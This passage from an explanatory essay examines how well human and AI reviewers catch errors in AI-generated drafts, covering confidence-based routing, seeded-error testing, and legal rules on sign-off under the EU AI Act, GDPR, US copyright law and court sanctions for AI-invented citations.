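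The experiment also does not establish that using different models caused the gain. On the 29 texts with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could be due to chance. The mixed pair may have beaten two Claude reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. The scoring program may also have undercounted Claude's correct findings, because it searched for Korean keywords and most of the Claude reviews were in English. The 56.7 percent figure comes from one of the best pairs of runs, and the lowest mixed pair found 44.7 percent.

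Anyone who receives such a review has to sort through many doubtful objections. Roughly seven in ten findings matched no planted error, although some may have been real defects. In 136 cases, the checking models flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent, apparently because they hadn't learned about it. A shop that sells newly launched products should expect the same kind of objection.

Asking the original model to review its work again in the same conversation is a poor substitute for a review in a new one. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) scored reviews on a scale that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct. A repeated review in the same conversation scored 21.7 percent, and a review in a new conversation scored 28.6 percent. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1 percent, too close to 28.6 percent to show a difference.

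### When the machine finds nothing wrong

A second model's verdict also changes how long a reviewer should spend on a draft. Suppose 10 percent of drafts are faulty, and the checking model flags 70 percent of the faulty ones and none of the sound ones. Among the drafts it passes, 3.2 percent are still faulty. With the costs in Lijo's example, a reviewer who knows this should spend about 7 minutes on such a draft instead of 12. The organisation saves time, but the error rate among released drafts stays the same.

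If the reviewer takes "no issues found" to mean that the draft is sound, she won't check it, and the whole 3.2 percent will go out. Even if she does check, the remaining faults are the ones the model missed, and they may be harder for her to catch too, as they seem to have been for Anthropic's testers.

Lijo tested how misplaced reassurance affects an AI reviewer, rather than a human one, that checks figures in briefs drawn from company accounts. The reviewer received 40 briefs, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure, and could look up nine figures in each. When it knew the true error rate, it let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it that only 3 percent of the briefs were wrong, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

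The reviewer was no worse at recognising errors, and it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. But it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs. Skipping the check was sensible given what it believed, because the stated rate of 3 percent was below the break-even rate of 4.5 percent. By the time values in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and let through errors equivalent to 135 minutes.

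A warning barely helped. In another round, Lijo instructed the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 briefs, it labelled the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5 percent of briefs went out with an error. Withholding reassuring information may be safer than adding a caution to it. An organisation could try this with people by hiding the second model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own. She would lose any time the verdict might have saved, but the two checks would be closer to independent.

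### Sending only doubtful drafts to a person

An organisation that can't review everything can have the AI system attach a confidence rating to each draft and send a reviewer only the lowest-rated ones. Nobody checks the other drafts, but the reviewer has more time for each one she reads. Faults are also more common among the drafts she reads, which should make her less likely to overlook them.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and a reviewer has time to read 300. She catches and repairs 80 percent of the faults in those 300.

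| Which drafts the reviewer reads | Faulty drafts she reads | Repaired | Faulty drafts released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, and low confidence usually signals a fault | 80 | 64 | 36 |
| 300, and confidence is unrelated to faults | 30 | 24 | 76 |
| 300, and the system is often confident when wrong | 10 | 8 | 92 |
| All 1,000, if she had the time | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Her skill is the same in every row. In the first row, she removes nearly two-thirds of the faults with less than a third of the work, while in the third, the same amount of work removes 8 percent. A log of her reviews would not show the problem, because it would contain only the drafts the system sent her.

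Ahuja measured how well stated confidence tracks errors by the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Systems that had to cite sources and state their confidence averaged 0.63, not much better than chance. Inspecting the least confident 49 percent of answers was still enough in most configurations. This is probably partly because the systems made few or no errors on the easier tasks, so a person could skip many answers whether or not the confidence scores were informative.

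The organisation also has to set the cut-off before it knows where the errors are. With hindsight, inspecting 40 percent of the answers would have been enough, but the cut-off set in advance required inspecting 49 percent. Having the system recheck its own work reduced this to 44 percent but did not improve accuracy. Errors then stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 configurations instead of 17, and the whole process took 2.3 times as long as plain output.

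A confidence cut-off can't catch an error that doesn't lower the system's confidence, such as a logo that resembles a trademark the system has never encountered. A person should therefore review some subjects, including safety claims and doses, however confident the system is. For other subjects, checking a random sample of the drafts that skipped review would show whether the confidence scores still track errors after the model or product range changes.

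### Measuring the reviewers

An organisation that has installed all of these aids still doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate, which it needs to calculate the released error rate with the formulas. The most direct way to estimate the catch rate is to test the reviewers with seeded errors.

The tester takes drafts that have passed a careful check, adds one realistic error to each, and mixes them unmarked into the reviewer's ordinary work. The tester also includes sound drafts left unaltered, to measure the false-rejection rate. Someone must keep every draft with a planted error from being released, whatever the reviewer decides.

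Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes much longer with naturally occurring errors than with planted ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example that applies equally to people and AI graders. If 20 of 1,000 items are defective, a representative sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Planting errors solves this problem, but the test still needs a fair number of them. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 46 to 88 percent. If she finds 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 percent.

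This result can be used in the editing formula. If reviewers catch 70 percent of faulty drafts and 10 percent of drafts arrive faulty, a little over 4 percent of released drafts are faulty. This keeps the earlier assumptions that 95 percent of repairs succeed and that editing damages 1 percent of sound drafts.

The measured rate applies only to the kinds of error that the tester planted. Lijo warns that seeded errors can overstate detection. His AI reviewer, given a limited number of lookups, caught 89 percent of the errors in which one company's figure appeared under another's name, which left a visible duplicate in the brief. It caught between 44 and 67 percent of other kinds of wrong figure. A tester who plants only misspellings will overestimate how many errors reviewers catch. A better source of errors to plant is the organisation's own record of past complaints and corrections, including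 omissions.

Planting too many errors also distorts the result, since people miss fewer faults when faults are common. Reviewers may also read more carefully when they know a test is under way. Planting errors at a low, constant rate avoids most of this distortion, if staff know about the practice but can't tell which drafts are affected. At one planted draft in 100, though, collecting 100 planted errors takes 10,000 drafts, so a small team has to pool its reviewers' results or accept a less precise estimate.

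Audits after release measure the natural errors that got through. An auditor checks a random sample of released items against the evidence, without knowing who reviewed each one. Suppose an editor repaired 70 faulty drafts out of 1,000 and released all 1,000, and the auditor finds 9 faulty items in a sample of 300. That 3 percent rate implies about 30 escaped errors in the whole batch. If all of her repairs worked and she introduced no new errors, her estimated catch rate is 70 out of 100. However, 9 in 300 is compatible with 14 to 56 escaped errors, which would put her catch rate between about 56 and 83 percent.

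The auditor examines what customers received, so the audit also covers changes made after approval, such as the word "not" that disappeared from the mobile version of the kettle copy. The audit works only if the auditor has better evidence or more time than the reviewer had. Otherwise the auditor will miss the same faults the reviewer missed, such as trademark conflicts.

Planted errors can also show whether another aid is worth using. An organisation could give a random half of its reviewers a display of sources beside each claim, and plant the same errors in both groups' work. This would take time, because the organisation would have to plant about 300 errors in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 80 percent from one of 70 percent.

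## Responsibility: what a human sign-off settles in law and professional rules

A measured catch rate tells an organisation how much its reviewers improve its content. It doesn't settle who answers for the errors they miss.

Suppose AI-generated copy gives the wrong capacity for a kettle. A freelance editor checks the copy against the product sheet and corrects the figure, but nobody records her name, and her contract excludes liability for mistakes. Her work makes the copy more accurate, but she is not answerable for it. On another day the editor is away, and the marketing director signs a form accepting responsibility for the copy without opening the file. The wrong capacity goes online, but the company knows who is responsible.

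The legal value of a sign-off depends on whether a rule requires a real check, a responsible person, or both. An EU rule on labelling AI-written text requires both. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it whether or not she checked it. US copyright requires neither and depends on what the person added.

### Review that removes the need for a label

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The organisation is exempt if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, including to text generated before that date but published after it.

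Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, a text counts as reviewed only if people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine its substance and at least check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that authority. Spelling checks, automated reviews, cursory approvals and the mere existence of an editorial policy don't qualify. If one AI system writes an article, another edits it and a person then corrects only the grammar, the article still needs a label.

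Review can therefore qualify for the exemption only if it goes beyond copy-checking and checks the facts. The power to edit seems to matter less. In one of the Commission's examples of sufficient review, an official approves an AI-generated public safety warning before it goes out. An official who could only accept or reject the warning might well meet the definition if she knew the subject and checked the facts first.

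The exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the sign-off. A newspaper that uses AI to shorten an approved article would have to review the shortened version or label it.

A regulator may still find it hard to establish whether anyone reviewed a particular text. In the accompanying code of practice, the European Commission (2026) expects signatories without existing editorial procedures to name the responsible person and describe the staff and procedures they use for review, but they don't have to document individual reviews. A description of procedures would not have revealed the lapse at *Politiken*, where nobody checked the fact box even though the newspaper's rules required human control of it.

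Readers can infer even less from a missing label. A person may have written or reviewed the text, the rule may not cover it, or the publisher may be breaking the law. According to the code, a label is meant to inform people of the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

The guidelines exclude advertisements and product descriptions from the rule unless they make claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The kettle draft could have fallen under the rule if the editor had left in its claim about energy use. Advertisers need evidence for their claims even when no label is required.

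The review exemption also covers only text. An AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is can count as a deep fake, and human approval does not remove the duty to label it. The T-shirt shop could have to label a realistic AI picture of a shirt if it showed much sharper printing than customers would receive. A cartoon printed on the shirt itself would be much less likely to mislead anyone.

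According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, the Act is binding, the guidelines are not, and following the voluntary code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission (2026) approved the text of the guidelines in July 2026, but they would apply only from their formal adoption, planned for when all the translations were ready. The Commission's web page for the document, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference. A company that leaves out a required label risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two.

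### Human oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the system that the reviewer oversees. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, called providers, must design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires providers to enable these people to "remain aware" of it.

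A provider might satisfy that last requirement without showing that overseers catch any particular share of errors. Awareness may also have little effect, just as a warning barely changed how much Lijo's AI reviewer checked. The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The organisation using the system usually controls workload, which is part of that context. *EU AI Act human oversight* summarises Article 26(2) as giving that organisation its own duties concerning its overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

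The law is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation acts on it, except in some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses.

Most of this is not yet in force. EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems within certain regulated products.

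Article 14 doesn't cover a tool for writing kettle copy or drawing T-shirt prints, however many errors it makes, because its intended use isn't on the high-risk list. Article 14 could cover the same language model if a company used it to rank job applicants. The AI system that designed the shelf bracket is a less obvious case, since a weak bracket can injure someone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarifies that an AI system fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, which isn't the purpose of software for designing attractive brackets. General product safety law can still apply to the bracket.

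### When human involvement in a decision is meaningful

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a loan is a typical example. The restriction doesn't cover choosing a T-shirt print, because that decides nothing about an individual.

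The restriction in Article 22 doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Under the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making, that involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

To pass the test, a reviewer needs power over the decision, whether or not she can edit the text. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application and drafts the letter. An employee who may rewrite the letter but not reopen the decision fails the test, even if she changes every sentence. A colleague who can't edit the letter could pass if he understands lending, reads the whole application and can stop the refusal.

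Regulators also look at how people use that power. The UK Information Commissioner's Office advises in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation instead of applying it routinely. If they almost always agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. Records of the reviewers' reasoning are more important when the agreement rate is high, although a high rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since written "meaningful human involvement" into the UK's statutory test.

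Courts have found human involvement too weak in practice. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an automated credit score can itself be the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A bank employee's later sign-off may therefore not change the legal position. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but legislators are still negotiating them.

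### Editing and choosing in US copyright law

The difference between editing a draft and accepting it is clearest in copyright. The US Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025) concluded that copyright can protect a person's own expression in a work made with AI, but not expression the AI system determined.

The Office found that prompts alone don't make the user an author, because generally available systems don't give users enough control over how the output expresses their ideas. It tried a detailed prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system had to fill in the cat's colouring, pose and expression, and it added a human hand that wasn't in the prompt. In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times doesn't solve the problem, because the user still has to wait and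 see what the system produces.

The Office also rejected the argument that people become authors by adopting an output they like. It compared choosing among uncontrolled outputs with curating a living garden, an allusion to a 2011 case in which a federal appeals court denied copyright in a wildflower display.

People can still protect what they contribute. If an artist uploads her own drawing and it remains perceptible in the output, she keeps her rights in that part. She can also own her creative changes to an output, or her creative arrangement of several outputs, without owning the AI-made material they contain.

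| What the person does | Effect on accuracy | Likely US copyright |
|---|---|---|
| The editor corrects the kettle's capacity and deletes the energy claim | Removes two faults | None from these changes |
| The editor rewrites the copy in her own words without opening the product sheet | Leaves the wrong capacity in place | Protects her wording |
| The shop owner clicks "accept" on a print | Blocks no fault in that print | None |
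| The shop owner draws a dog of his own on an accepted print | None | Protects the dog |

The first editor did the better review but gets no copyright from it, because a capacity is a fact, which copyright doesn't protect, and deleting a sentence adds no expression of her own. The second editor's work did create a copyright, which her employer would usually own, but her version gives the wrong capacity. Copyright is therefore no evidence that anybody checked the content.

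If the shop owner only accepted a print, a competitor could probably copy it in the United States without infringing any copyright of his. He might still gain trademark rights by using it as his logo, because those depend on use in trade, not authorship. Even without a copyright in the print, he could be sued for infringing someone else's.

Choosing among AI outputs can count as authorship if a person makes enough creative choices within one work. In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had repeatedly selected areas, regenerated them and combined the results. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material. By contrast, in its 2023 decision on the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the individual AI images. It considered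 some of the author's retouching too minor to protect.

The Office's report doesn't bind the courts, which have yet to settle how much human work copyright requires. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Stephen Thaler had listed his machine as the sole author, so the court didn't have to decide how much human work is enough. Jason Allen raised that question in a separate lawsuit about a prize-winning image he made with at least 624 prompts and some later editing. Other countries may reach different answers. For example, the UK's 1988 copyright law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author of a computer-generated work, although the government has consulted on removing that protection.

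### The lawyer who signs

A lawyer who signs and files a document in US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, her legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule long predates generative AI and contains no exception for it.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first widely reported case in which lawyers submitted court decisions invented by AI. Steven Schwartz did the research and got the decisions from ChatGPT, and Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading them. The judge imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm. LoDuca's signature made him responsible for a check he had not done.

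A California appeals court set a stricter rule in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), holding that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". The court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions in an opening brief were invented, and it ordered the lawyer to pay $10,000. The lawyer said he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve them and checked the results for errors with other AI tools. He had not read the final text before filing it.

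The California court requires a named person to fact-check every citation in the version she files. A second AI model can't do this for her. The rule is unusually specific because the check is well defined. Anyone with a legal database can confirm within minutes whether a decision exists, though checking whether it supports the argument takes longer. For other uses of AI, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task.

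Courts have become less willing to accept ignorance as an excuse. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeals court in New Orleans ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a reply brief containing invented quotations and misstatements. The court found that she had used AI to draft much of the brief and had not verified the result.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By spring 2026 it contained more than 1,000 cases worldwide. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the total doesn't measure how many lawyers have made this mistake. Like Press Gazette's list of newsroom failures, the database can't be used to work out how often such errors occur.

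### Blame without control

Someone who signs for an AI system's work may have little power to prevent its errors. Elish (2019) described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, drawing on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with only limited control over a technological system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system.

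An editor who has to approve 200 product descriptions in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, and her manager decides how many the AI system writes. If she must sign each one, the company can blame her for errors that its own schedule made likely. Naito argues more generally that review becomes nominal when the volume persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity, even though they remain accountable for the errors.

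The lawyer in *Noland*, by contrast, chose the tools, knew how to look up a case, and could have waited to file until he had read his own brief. Elish's objection applies to a signer who lacks the time, the evidence or the power to stop the release, so it doesn't excuse someone who has all three and doesn't check the work.

Green (2022) aimed a related objection at lawmakers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He argued that the policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt and by shifting responsibility from the agencies and vendors behind it to front-line staff. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the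 public should be able to review the agency's case.

His argument is weaker where checking is easy, as it is for an editor who can compare the copy with a product sheet. But his demand for evidence still applies, and an organisation could meet it by planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

A defender of oversight rules can reply that liability gives organisations a reason to pay for proper checking. In the earlier calculation for editing 1,000 drafts, an editor with a 35 percent catch rate releases about 76 faulty drafts, and one with a 90 percent catch rate releases about 24. If each escaped error costs the company €500, better checking saves it about €26,000, or €26 a draft, which would pay for a good deal of an editor's time. If only one error in ten leads to a claim, the saving falls to €2.60 a draft. If the contract makes a freelance editor bear the whole cost, the company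 saves nothing by giving her more time.

The reply therefore works only if the penalty reaches whoever sets the budget. Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. But in *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama used powers other than Rule 11 to sanction three lawyers after one of them had added ChatGPT's invented citations to a draft. She reprimanded all three and disqualified them from the case but spared their firm, which she found had acted reasonably. She also concluded that fines and public embarrassment had not been enough to deter other lawyers. The growth of Charlotin's database seems to support that conclusion, although lawyers also use AI more than they did in 2023, and courts have learned to look for invented cases.

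Hiring more reviewers may not be enough either. Naito calculates that if the work needing review grows by 30 percent a year, doubling review capacity delays a shortfall by only 2.6 years. That calculation concerns institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how much people submit. A retailer can generate fewer product descriptions, so liability might improve its checking by leading it to limit output as well as spend more on review.

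An organisation can also be liable for AI-generated content that no human signed off. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.
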